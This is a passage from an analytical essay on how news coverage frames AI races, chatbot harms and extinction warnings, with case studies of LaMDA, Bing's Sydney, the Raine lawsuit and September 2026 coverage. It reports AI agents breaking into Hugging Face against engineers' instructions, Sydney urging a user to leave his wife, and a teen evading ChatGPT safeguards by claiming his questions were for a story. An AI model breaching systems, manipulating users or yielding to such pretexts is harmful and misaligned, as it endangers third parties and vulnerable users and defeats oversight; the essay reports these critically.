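The mix of sources is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to learn about journalism. Three press release services (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire) supplied about 43 percent of the AI articles and 509 of the 1,702 occurrences of the competition frame (30 percent). In most of those 509, companies and other organisations were describing themselves. The Killer Robots frame was slightly more common than competition at the New York Times, with 121 occurrences to 105, while competition led at CNN by 119 to 55. The database did not include the Wall Street Journal or the Washington Post.

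Imbrie and colleagues suggest that foreign policy specialists' views, which hardened between 2012 and 2015, may have spread to general audiences. The evidence for this is thin. In both studies, the frame's share of AI articles was highest in 2015, and in the larger study it then fell and levelled out.

The counts also combine races between countries with races between companies. AI companies accounted for 36 percent of the organisations mentioned alongside the competition frame, US government bodies for 17 percent and foreign governments for 1.4 percent, while Donald Trump was the person mentioned most. Imbrie and colleagues recommend that later studies separate rivalry between states from companies' competition for talent. That would help, because there can be strong evidence that two companies are racing even when the evidence of a race between two countries is weak.

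### News about the United States and China

Since then, researchers have paid most attention to the countries. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A 'New Arms Race'?*, studied how the Washington Post and the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, portray the competition for leadership in AI. They analysed 3,055 texts, coding some by hand and using software to search for listed words and for the names of people, places and organisations. Comparing newspapers from two media cultures is a good way to find out whether the "arms race" is mainly an American story. But this kind of software is best at identifying who is racing. To record what the racers give up, a coder has to connect, for example, a shortened test in one paragraph with a rival's launch in another.

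Xie and Jiang (2025), in *Digital technology races between China and the US*, examined 2,106 reports published in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal between 2016 and 2023. They combined counts with critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language reflects and supports power. They found growing "techno-nationalism", the treatment of technology as a matter of national strength. In their account, the Journal focuses on competition for markets, while the Times pays more attention to surveillance, human rights and governance.

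All 2,106 reports were about Chinese digital technology, including 5G networks and online shopping as well as AI, so the study can show how the two papers wrote about China's rise but not how much of their AI coverage described a race. Surveillance in China is also a different kind of harm from the one at issue here, because readers learn about the rival's conduct but not about what either country does to keep up.

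*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), a newer and broader study, analysed 8,924 articles centred on AI from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, dating from January 2022 to September 2024. Two language models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote a one-sentence moral for every article and reduced it to two or three keywords. "Competitiveness", "progress" and "prosperity" were less typical of North American morals than of those elsewhere, while words such as "risk", "exploitation" and "greed" were more typical.

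Alongside those words, competitiveness is something to strive for, and an article that praises it is close to the opposite of one that blames competition for a rushed release. "Greed" is closer to a cause, but it attributes the problem to somebody's character. The comparison also shows only which words set North America apart, not how many North American articles mention a race, and the two models' lists of top keywords overlapped only modestly.

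Much of the apparent North American worry about AI, perhaps most of it, may reflect the usual tone of the region's news. Piper and Pearman estimated a 33 percent chance that a North American AI article was negative, compared with 41 percent for other articles from the same outlets. North American AI articles were 15 percentage points more likely than those from other regions to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap fell to 5 points after they adjusted for how negative the articles were.

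The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news reports of AI incidents into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks. These are kinds of harm, so they probably wouldn't show whether a rushed launch led to an incident.

None of these studies reports how often the news presents competition as a cause of risk. The six-country study by Allaham and colleagues comes closest, but it gives no separate figure for racing. No newer count has turned up.

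### Does talk of a race make the race worse?

Some writers think the contest frame does harm as well as leaving things out. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned in 2018 that the rhetoric of a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Since then, the argument has been that race talk makes regulation look like a handicap and gives the rival a reason to speed up.

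There is good evidence that companies use talk of an AI race to oppose regulation. When Congress considered antitrust bills in 2021, an industry lobby group published a paper arguing that they endangered national security. Former defence and intelligence officials followed with a similar letter, and the AI Now Institute cites a Politico investigation that found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations that large technology companies fund or work with. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports that in 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". It also reports that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration on the government's AI plan, in support of requests that included weaker copyright limits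 on training data.

Industry also uses more consistent imagery than its critics. Stone, in *International AI Narratives Research* (2024), studied 300,000 words by politicians, officials, companies, campaigners and others in the EU, the UK and the US. Industry speakers repeatedly used the image of a race, with the same logic each time, while campaigners and academics switched between many images. The study sampled speakers, not news coverage, but a reporter who quotes both sides will probably hear the race described more clearly than any alternative.

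Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines the reasoning behind all this. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that a country must give up safety rules in order to win. He accepts for the sake of argument that national security is what counts, and points out that the belief then depends on three assumptions:

- A lead gained by skipping rules lasts. Abiri replies that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months.
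- Rules slow innovation down considerably. He argues that clear rules often help, because companies invest more readily when they know what the law will require. Much of the research he draws on here concerns environmental regulation, so it may not carry over to AI.
- Winning without safeguards makes a country safer. He thinks the reverse is true, since the same haste makes cyberattacks and biological weapons easier for everybody and could eventually produce systems that nobody controls.

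This is a strong argument against the policy even if the race is real, but it is weaker evidence that race talk causes the policy. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, whose supporters warned of losing to China, but the ban never became law. President Biden's 2021 order on competition rejected the claim that America needs monopolies to match foreign ones. Transformer's article also shows that politicians have used the race to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to win it, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. If the same frame can support either policy, lobbying power and party politics probably explain more than the frame does.

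The other part of the argument is that race talk can be self-fulfilling. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* describes a feedback loop in which Western talk of a winner-take-all contest pushes China to accelerate, which alarms the West. Transformer's article gives an example from a 2025 conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant complained that the US AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

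Talk can have this effect only if each side would cooperate with a rival it trusted, so race talk is most dangerous where cooperation is possible. In the prisoner's dilemma between companies A and B, shipping had the higher payoff whatever the rival did, so news about the rival's intentions would not change either company's choice. But if the payoff for shipping alone is 2.5 instead of 4, a company does better to test if it thinks the chance that its rival will test is above two-thirds. If stories about a ruthless rival lower its estimate from 80 percent to 50, it will ship. The rival, reading similar stories, will do the same, confirming each company's fear about the other.

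### The rivalry is real, but over what?

A journalist could fairly reply that the United States and China do compete over AI, and that playing this down would mislead readers. In 2017 the Chinese government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Abiri cites the closing gap as an argument against deregulation, but it is also evidence that China is a serious competitor. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026), China's strategy of releasing open models has begun to succeed, and a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI briefly ranked first among open models on an independent index. Leaders also have a reason to care who wins. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* notes that large technological advantages have tended to come before dominance in world affairs.

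Transformer's article disputes a narrower claim, that China is racing the United States to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. China's main AI strategy document does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI applications through the economy. The latest five-year plan mentions AGI only cautiously, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power to build it. But the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, though their companies have much less money than their American rivals.

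Both accounts can be right, because two countries can compete hard over exports, chips and weapons without pursuing the same goal. The question "Is China winning the AI race?" has no true answer until someone says what the race is for. A reporter who asked every source to define that goal would improve on much of the coverage that treats AI as a contest.

The sources' own roles in the debate also matter. The journalist who wrote Transformer's article also worked on a research paper making the same case, with Ó hÉigeartaigh among the co-authors. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder also funded CSET, which it lists among the organisations that apparently shaped the Biden administration's policy on China. If Transformer is right, CSET helped to shape US policy in the race, as well as counting uses of the race frame and warning that an arms race narrative could lead countries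 to neglect safety.

Accuracy does not settle the dispute either, because a set of true statements can still be one-sided. The forum post *Careless talk on US-China AI competition* criticises a 2023 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, for encouraging a mindset of conflict through its choice of which facts to emphasise and which to leave out. Entman's point about selection applies here, to a safety group as much as to a chip company.

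Critics who want more coverage of competitive pressure should consider that companies can also use it as an excuse. If a company says it shortened a test because of competition from China, a reporter who presents that as the cause without checking it helps the company lobby. This is less of a problem in reports about rival companies in the same country, since nobody in the dispute denies that OpenAI and Google compete.

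### Evidence that would tell them apart

Counts of newspaper articles cannot show whether competition with China affects AI companies' release decisions. Records of those decisions would help most, and court cases, leaks and official inquiries can produce them. If the people who shortened a test wrote about a competitor's launch date and never mentioned China, then the race with China is mainly an argument that companies use in Washington. If they regularly discussed Chinese models, the pressure is real at that company, however its lobbyists use it.

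To test the feedback loop, researchers would have to separate the effects of language from the effects of policy. Palladium's example includes a $47.5 billion Chinese fund for the domestic chip industry, but American export controls would give China a reason to build its own chips even if no American had ever spoken of a "race". It would be better to find moments when the language changed but the controls did not, and then check whether Chinese officials cited that language when they approved new spending or relaxed a safety rule. Such moments may be rare, since governments usually adopt harsh language and harsh measures at the same time.

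The effect on regulation is easier to study. Researchers could compare similar bills, with and without the China argument raised against them, and check whether undecided legislators changed their positions. They would also need to find out where those legislators heard the argument. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, the head of the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the president that America must win the AI war. Lobbyists also make the case in person, so the argument could persuade legislators even if no reporter repeated it.

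## Case studies: stories about chatbots and the people they harm

Counting articles shows how often a subject comes up, while reading a few stories closely helps show what a particular reporter knew and decided to print. Three of the best-known stories are about a Google engineer who thought a chatbot was sentient, a columnist whom Microsoft's chatbot urged to leave his wife, and a 16-year-old who confided in ChatGPT before he died by suicide. Competition between AI companies was part of the background each time, but the early headlines were about a chatbot and one person, and the first reports left the competition out or mentioned it in passing.

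### LaMDA, June 2022

*The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) is a Washington Post profile of Blake Lemoine. Lemoine had signed up to test whether LaMDA, Google's unreleased chatbot, used discriminatory or hateful language, and came to believe it was a person. Google reviewed his evidence, rejected it and put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy.

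The article is more sceptical than its headline. Tiku explains that such models rely on pattern recognition, and she quotes the linguist Emily Bender on people's habit of imagining a mind behind machine-generated words. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no, and Lemoine told her this was because she had never treated it like one. She attributes the illusion mainly to a human weakness for fluent text. She also cites a company decision, writing that Google pushed out two leaders of its ethical AI team over a paper that warned about this illusion.

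Competition comes up mainly in Google's defence. A spokesman said that other organisations had already released similar models, while Google was taking a "restrained, careful approach". In the game between companies A and B, Google was claiming to be the company that tests longer while its rival releases, the worst position in the table. A reporter interested in how competition pushes companies to deploy would have asked how long Google could keep holding back. Tiku reports that Google's chief executive planned to build LaMDA into products from Search to its voice assistant, but nobody in the article discusses how a rival's launch might affect the schedule.

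Other outlets framed the story differently. Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022) opens with the question of whether artificial intelligence can come alive. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, called the claim ridiculous in the headline but added that it pointed to big problems in the field. The newsletter writer Max Read thought the Post's article was careful and sensitive, and noted that excerpts from Lemoine's transcripts circulated widely on Twitter soon after it appeared. Many people probably saw the chatbot's lines about fearing death without Tiku's reporting.

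### Sydney, February 2023

Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in OpenAI chatbot on 7 February 2023. Nine days later the New York Times published Kevin Roose's column about it, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. Roose (2023) described a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and told him he was unhappily married. Other testers had similar trouble. GBH (2023) reported on a technology journalist whom the chatbot had compared to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

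Roose is careful to say that he pushed the chatbot on purpose, that most people will use it for homework and shopping, and that it could not carry out any of the destructive acts it described. He suggests that the model may have been drawing on science fiction, or that his own questions about its "shadow self" may have set the tone. Either could explain why a language model wrote strange sentences, but not why Microsoft had let people outside the company use it in that state, which is the more obvious question once Roose has concluded that it is "not ready for human contact".

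Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that the conversation was "part of the learning process" and that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". He may have been right that few testers would have thought to spend two hours talking to a chatbot about its feelings. But his claim is also an argument for releasing chatbots early, and Roose does not press him on it.

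Roose does not discuss the rivalry with Google, although Microsoft had been open about it. On the day of the launch, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he hoped Google would show that it could dance, and that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". His remarks are good evidence that Microsoft wanted to force a response, but they do not show that anyone there shortened a test to launch sooner. To find that out, a reporter would have needed a schedule or an employee willing to talk.

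(One copy of Roose's column has the label "The A.I. Race" above it. The label may be a later addition. If it is original, the Times filed the column under a race that Roose does not discuss.)

Two days after the column, Mollman (2023) reported the chatbot's odd behaviour in Fortune alongside the billions that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. The investment gave Microsoft a reason to launch the chatbot, but it is not evidence that a rival affected the launch date.

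### The Raine lawsuit, August 2025

Adam Raine, a Californian, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. The New York Times' *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* (2025) was the first report. The Independent's headline for Lubin (2025), *A California teen died by suicide*, included the family's statement that AI had "coached" him, and 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims* also presented the chatbot as the one that acted.

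The Times article covers much more than its headline. It includes OpenAI's admission that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and it describes how Adam got around them by saying that his questions were for a story. It also reports that an earlier version of the chatbot responded to talk of suicide only with a crisis hotline. OpenAI changed it to share the hotline and keep talking, because experts said that continuing the conversation might help more and users disliked being cut off. A suicide researcher warns in the article that there is rarely one reason for such a death.

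The Times article does not mention rival companies' launches or how long OpenAI tested the model, though the lawsuit covers both. In *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, Edelson, Wade-Scott, Scharg and colleagues (2025) write, "Months earlier, facing competition from Google and others, OpenAI launched its latest model", and in the same sentence list features that they believe OpenAI designed to create emotional dependence. The article quotes this sentence from "OpenAI launched" onwards. Newspapers often trim quotations, and the shortened version is fair to the charge about design, but it omits the only words in the sentence that name a competitor.

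Edelson and colleagues allege that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new model on 14 May, and that he moved the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, from later in the year to 13 May. To meet the new date, they allege, OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time to look for dangerous behaviour. If this is true, it closely resembles the invented example of the maker that cut its tests from eight weeks to three.

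Some reporters picked this up early. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a 'dark and hopeless place'* (2025), published two days after the filing, reports the claim that Altman moved the deadline to compete with Google, making proper testing impossible. The claim appears more than halfway down the article, after the chats, the company's condolences and the other lawsuits. The German broadcaster DW put a similar claim in the caption of a photograph of Altman. Entman's warning about scattered facts applies to both articles, since a reader could easily finish either one thinking it was about a dangerous chatbot.

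### How strong is the allegation about testing?

The lawyers attribute the one-week figure to unnamed "reports". They also quote an OpenAI employee who said that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. At the time of filing, the claim seems to have rested on what employees had already told other people, probably including journalists. It reappears in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), about a man's delusions, and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), about a suicide. But Tech Justice Law also worked on the Raine case, so the repetition adds little evidence.

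Even if the one-week figure is accurate, it is unclear whether a longer test would have saved Adam. Edelson and colleagues themselves cite a later OpenAI document that appears to show that the company first tested GPT-4o for self-harm instructions one question at a time, and that the model got a perfect score. When OpenAI tested the same model with conversations of several turns, its score fell to 73.5 percent. More months of single questions would probably have produced more perfect scores. A longer schedule could have helped if the staff had used it to test longer conversations, which is plausible but unproven.

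The lawyers also argue that OpenAI deliberately chose the flattering tone and the memory feature to keep people using the product. More testing would not remove a feature that the company wanted. Competition could still be the cause, but more through competition for users' attention than through pressure over the launch date. A reporter would need different evidence for each of these explanations.

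OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a court filing reported in Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company blames his "misuse" of the product and points out that its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. According to the filing, Adam told ChatGPT that he had first had suicidal thoughts at 11, and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI adds that the family's lawyers quoted his chats selectively.

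That statement does not address how long OpenAI tested GPT-4o. In a public interview that the lawyers quote, Altman answered more generally that companies learn to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback while the stakes are fairly low. Scott made much the same argument about Bing, but it is weaker here because OpenAI later tested the longer conversations itself.

### Delusions, and where the lawsuits stand

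By August 2025 the New York Times was describing a growing number of reports of people whose conversations with chatbots had turned delusional. Seven more families or users sued OpenAI in California that November. Four of the cases are about suicides and three are about delusions, according to Orlins's *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a newsletter strongly critical of the company.

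Headlines about such cases differ in whether they assign responsibility to the chatbot or the company. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* assigns it to the chatbot, and its summary gives a lack of safeguards as the alleged cause. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) assigns it to OpenAI. The woman who filed that lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her. Only experiments can show whether readers notice the difference.

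State governments have since sued as well. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They also accuse it of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing, and they cite its own admissions about the AI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents. The lawsuits, which began with chatbots and teenagers, now extend to AI agents, the kind of system that worries people who write about loss of control.

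KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December 2026, when no court had settled whether OpenAI is liable. The article opens with a painting by Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy whose father is one of the plaintiffs.

### Did the anecdote hide the cause?

The complaint about chatbot stories fits the Sydney column best. Nadella's remarks were public and the product was new and clearly unready, yet Roose still looked for the cause inside the model. The complaint fits the LaMDA article less well, because Google had not released the chatbot and Tiku did report on decisions inside the company. She left out the pressure on Google to stop being careful, but that pressure was harder to see before ChatGPT.

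The Raine family's lawyers put a dated, checkable claim about a rival's launch into a court document. This gave journalists a reason to include the claim in stories about the family, which reached readers who would never have opened an article about release schedules. The first report left the claim out, but others included it within two days.

Reporters can also uncover company decisions without a lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times mentions a Reuters investigation that found an internal Meta document allowing chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta said such conversations should not be allowed and that it was revising the document. The document showed that somebody had written a rule permitting these conversations, whereas a story about one child's disturbing chat would have suggested a malfunction.

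Lawsuits are a limited source of structural explanations because they need a defendant. Lawyers therefore have every reason to present competition as OpenAI's motive and little reason to ask whether Google was under the same pressure. This focus on one company also shapes the remedies. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Raines want age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods. These measures could protect users, but they would not stop another company from moving a launch forward by a few months.

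### The case for these stories

Journalists would have good reason to report these deaths even if they had no structural cause. A family lost a son, there is a record of the chats, and OpenAI said after his death that some of its safeguards had not worked as intended. Parents who read about the case learned that a homework aid could become harmful, which they would not have learned from an article about incentives in the AI industry.

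The coverage and lawsuits also seem to have changed products. Thubron credits the Raine suit with several changes, including a ban on discussing suicide with users under 18, though OpenAI relaxed some related restrictions a month later. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) dates its parental controls to September 2025, the month after the suit.

The link to legislation is weaker. In June 2025, two months before the Raines sued, California's Senate passed a bill requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The governor signed it that October. Adam's case cannot have prompted the bill, but the bill's sponsor used the case to argue for it. Earlier reports, such as those about a 14-year-old who died after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot, may have mattered more.

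So the critics could reasonably ask reporters to add a paragraph on who chose the chatbot's release date and why, but not to write fewer stories like these.

### Why famous cases cannot show what is typical

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when the Raines sued. If it made a crisis worse for one user in a million, that would be 700 people. If it did so for one in 10,000, that would be 70,000. Reporters could find twenty grieving families with saved chats in either case, and their articles would look the same.

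The New York Times called such cases rare, which may well be right, but dividing the known cases by the number of users gives only a minimum rate. Adam's parents found his chats because they searched his phone, and other families may never look. A suicide after long conversations with a chatbot does not show that the chatbot caused it, because some people in any group of 700 million will die by suicide. To establish cause, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who used a chatbot differently or not at all. The Times cites a study by OpenAI and MIT that linked heavier daily use to more loneliness, and a survey of 1,006 users of the companion app Replika who mostly reported benefits. Neither shows what effect the chatbots had, because lonely people may use chatbots more, and people who felt worse may have deleted the app.

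These three famous stories are not typical of journalism, and famous deaths are not typical of what happens to ChatGPT's users. Human-computer interaction was the smallest category of harm in the six-country count by Allaham and colleagues, which a reader of these stories would not expect. The stories also can't show how often reporters leave out competition, since someone could pick three other articles that mention it in the headline.

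The Raine case offers a way to measure that. The claim about the launch date was in a public document from 26 August 2025, so every journalist who covered the lawsuit could have used it. Researchers could collect all the news reports from the first week and record which ones mention the shortened tests, how far down the mention appears, and whether they name Google.

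## Case studies: coverage of warnings that AI could end humanity

Stories about people harmed by chatbots often left out competition between AI companies. Coverage of extinction warnings is more mixed, because some of the people issuing them have blamed a race between companies. By September 2026, when such warnings led the American evening news, several print reports used the word "racing" in their first lines. Television gave more attention to the danger and to President Trump's quarrel with the companies' leaders, at least in the passages that critics of the coverage have quoted.

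### 2023: a letter that blamed a race and a sentence that blamed nobody

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The letter said AI labs were in an "out-of-control race" and asked all of them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It thus presented competition as a cause of the danger, and its remedy addressed that cause, since a pause that binds every lab removes the fear of falling behind. The New York Times headline, *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I., Citing 'Profound Risks to Society'*, included the most famous signatory, the remedy and the danger, but didn't mention the race.

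The *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence, its signatories called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The researcher David Krueger had suggested a sentence instead of a letter so that more people could agree to it. In Entman's terms, the sentence defines a problem but gives no cause, assigns no blame and hardly proposes a remedy. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic probably found it easier to sign because it did not accuse them of anything.

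News coverage focused on who had signed the statement. The New York Times ran the headline *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, and the Washington Post's headline also attributed the warning to "tech leaders." Reporters could have asked why the leaders of competing companies were building something they considered so dangerous, but the statement itself contained no explanation they could quote.

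The statement drew criticism within days. The Atlantic published *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* on 2 June, and the researcher Timnit Gebru objected to hearing such warnings from people who had invested billions in the companies. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the organisation behind the statement, had already said on its release that societies can manage several risks at once. Both sides repeated these arguments almost unchanged in 2026.

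### Autumn 2025: a book and a call for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The title implies that nobody gains by being first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task) if it kills everyone no matter who builds it. On 22 October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

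Soares later judged that none of this had reached a wide public. "The message never broke containment until now," he said in Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun*, which describes the second week of September 2026. That is an exaggeration, since in 2023 the British prime minister shared the one-sentence statement and the White House press secretary answered questions about it. But Daniel Roher, a film-maker in the same article, had a similar experience. His documentary about AI risk made less of an impression than he had hoped when it came out in March 2026. Friends and relatives began calling him about it in September.

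### The events of 2026

Unlike the earlier warnings, those of September 2026 followed an incident that investigators had already documented:

- 16 July: Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data, disclosed that somebody had broken into its systems. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had probably done it while the company was testing them.
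- 26 August: OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood, published reports on the breach.
- 8 September: Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Wall Street Journal carried his warning and CNN interviewed him on the same day. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and still works there, agreed within minutes and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade.
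- 12 September: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him.
- 14 September: AI led the evening news on ABC, NBC and CBS.
- 15 September: ABC's evening news opened with Trump rejecting the warnings, which he called a "hoax".

Coxon was an unlikely person to set this off. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian account of a New York Times essay, calls him an unknown researcher and notes that the warning was his first post on X. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls it odd that a junior employee caused such a stir by repeating what others had said for years, and suggests that his posts may have been the final straw for a public already uneasy about AI. That is plausible, but the breach came just before the posts, and the chief executives and the president joined in just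 after them, so nobody can tell how much attention the posts would have drawn on their own.

| | Spring 2023 | Autumn 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What set off the coverage** | An open letter, then a one-sentence statement | A book, then a statement | A resignation, weeks after reports on a breach |
| **Who spoke** | Researchers and technology executives | Two long-standing critics, then scientists and celebrities | Current and former employees, then rival chief executives |
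| **Cause named** | A race between labs (letter); none (statement) | Building superintelligence at all, whoever does it | Companies "racing" to superintelligence |
| **Remedy named** | A six-month pause (letter); treating the risk as a priority (statement) | A ban | A slowdown that companies coordinate |

Nobody appears to have published a count of the airtime or articles devoted to these warnings in September 2026. The best evidence of volume is the three evening newscasts of 14 September. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, Jorge Bonilla (2026) calls AI the "consensus top story" that night. According to TheWrap's *'World News Tonight' Wins 10th Straight Season, Tops TV for 32 Weeks*, the programmes averaged 8.4 million viewers on ABC, 6.5 million on NBC and just over 4 million on CBS during the season that ended the day before. These season averages total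 roughly 19 million viewers, but they are not ratings for that evening.

The missing count matters because the amount of coverage may affect people more than its content. TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* cites a 1999 paper by George Gaskell of the London School of Economics, who found that public fear followed the volume of coverage rather than the size of the risk. Anecdotes from September 2026 are consistent with this. The Hindustan Times article describes parents who approached a congressman at a hockey game, a Miami congregation with questions for its pastor, and medical-device companies that raised AI in calls with a software supplier. But its reporters were looking for worried people, and not everyone they found had persuaded others. A counsellor in Detroit who sent Coxon's CNN interview to her friends said a few agreed and others thought she was the weird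 one.

### Who or what "went rogue"

Coverage of the Hugging Face breach shows how much wording can affect who seems responsible for an event. Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, complains that journalists widely described OpenAI's model as having "gone rogue", as if it were a serial killer. In August, Fortune ran the headline *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. As in the invented headline about the heart patient, the wording presents the machine as both the cause of the harm and the one to blame for it.

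Ball prefers the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's explanation, on which OpenAI is at fault for poor security. She points out that the safeguards that normally prevent hacking were off, that engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and that people could have shut it down at any time had they been watching. Ball adds that an outside report on the breach used office terms for the agents, such as "coordinators" and "recruiters". The linguist Brigitte Nerlich told him that nobody had similarly described the corporation as the party responsible for the experiment.

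This correction is fair, but "gone rogue" is partly true. The agents did something OpenAI's staff had not intended, and Ball himself writes that they acted against the engineers' instructions. A report of an accident should include both facts, because a reader who learns only one will draw the wrong lesson.

Neither version covers competition. Fear of a rival can cause haste, and haste can cause poor security, but Mitchell's account does not establish either link. In the Uber case, investigators learned that engineers had switched off the emergency brake and why they had done so. To blame the breach on a race, a reporter would need similar detail about OpenAI, such as evidence that someone postponed a security check to meet a launch date.

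### How often did reporters blame competition?

Amodei's essay and an employees' letter called *Pacing the Frontier* both stress competition between companies. So did Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". "Racing" is ambiguous, since it can mean that the companies are competing or merely that they are hurrying. Print and online reporters handled his accusation in several ways:

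- Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* puts it in the first sentence and calls OpenAI Anthropic's rival, so the reader learns at once that two competitors are involved.
- TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes it in the third sentence. The article goes on to discuss the companies' lobbying against regulation more than their rivalry with each other.
- The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* goes further and gives an "arms race" between companies as a reason why nobody stops. Each has spent a fortune and is trying to build the best model before somebody else does.
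- O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, quotes a Financial Times headline that named the "AI race" as the cause.
- Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in late October, calls the two companies rivals and keeps "gambling with our lives" but drops "racing".

On television, competition was much less prominent in the lines that Fox News' *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026) quotes. Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's *Today* on 14 September with "Doomsday warning!" and said that the country's leading AI developers wanted a slowdown because humanity was at risk. The next evening, ABC's David Muir said that three top AI "rivals" now agreed it was time to slow down, alarmed by "how quickly this is all moving". The word "rivals" makes their agreement sound surprising but does not explain why they had been going so fast,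 and his description of the pace makes it sound like something that happened to the companies. But Fox picked these lines to show alarmism, and either programme may have discussed competition later.

Guthrie and Muir both reported the remedy but not the problem it solves. In his essay, Amodei says competition keeps Anthropic from just slowing down, even if he thinks AI companies are moving too fast. In the game between companies A and B, the one that tests longer while the other ships gets the worst result, so each has a reason to wait for an agreement. Anthropic said something similar when it answered Coxon. According to TechCentral.ie, it asked for a "lawful, verifiable" way for companies to pace their releases together. The method would presumably need to be verifiable because neither side would trust the other's word, and lawful because rivals who agree to delay products may break antitrust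 law.

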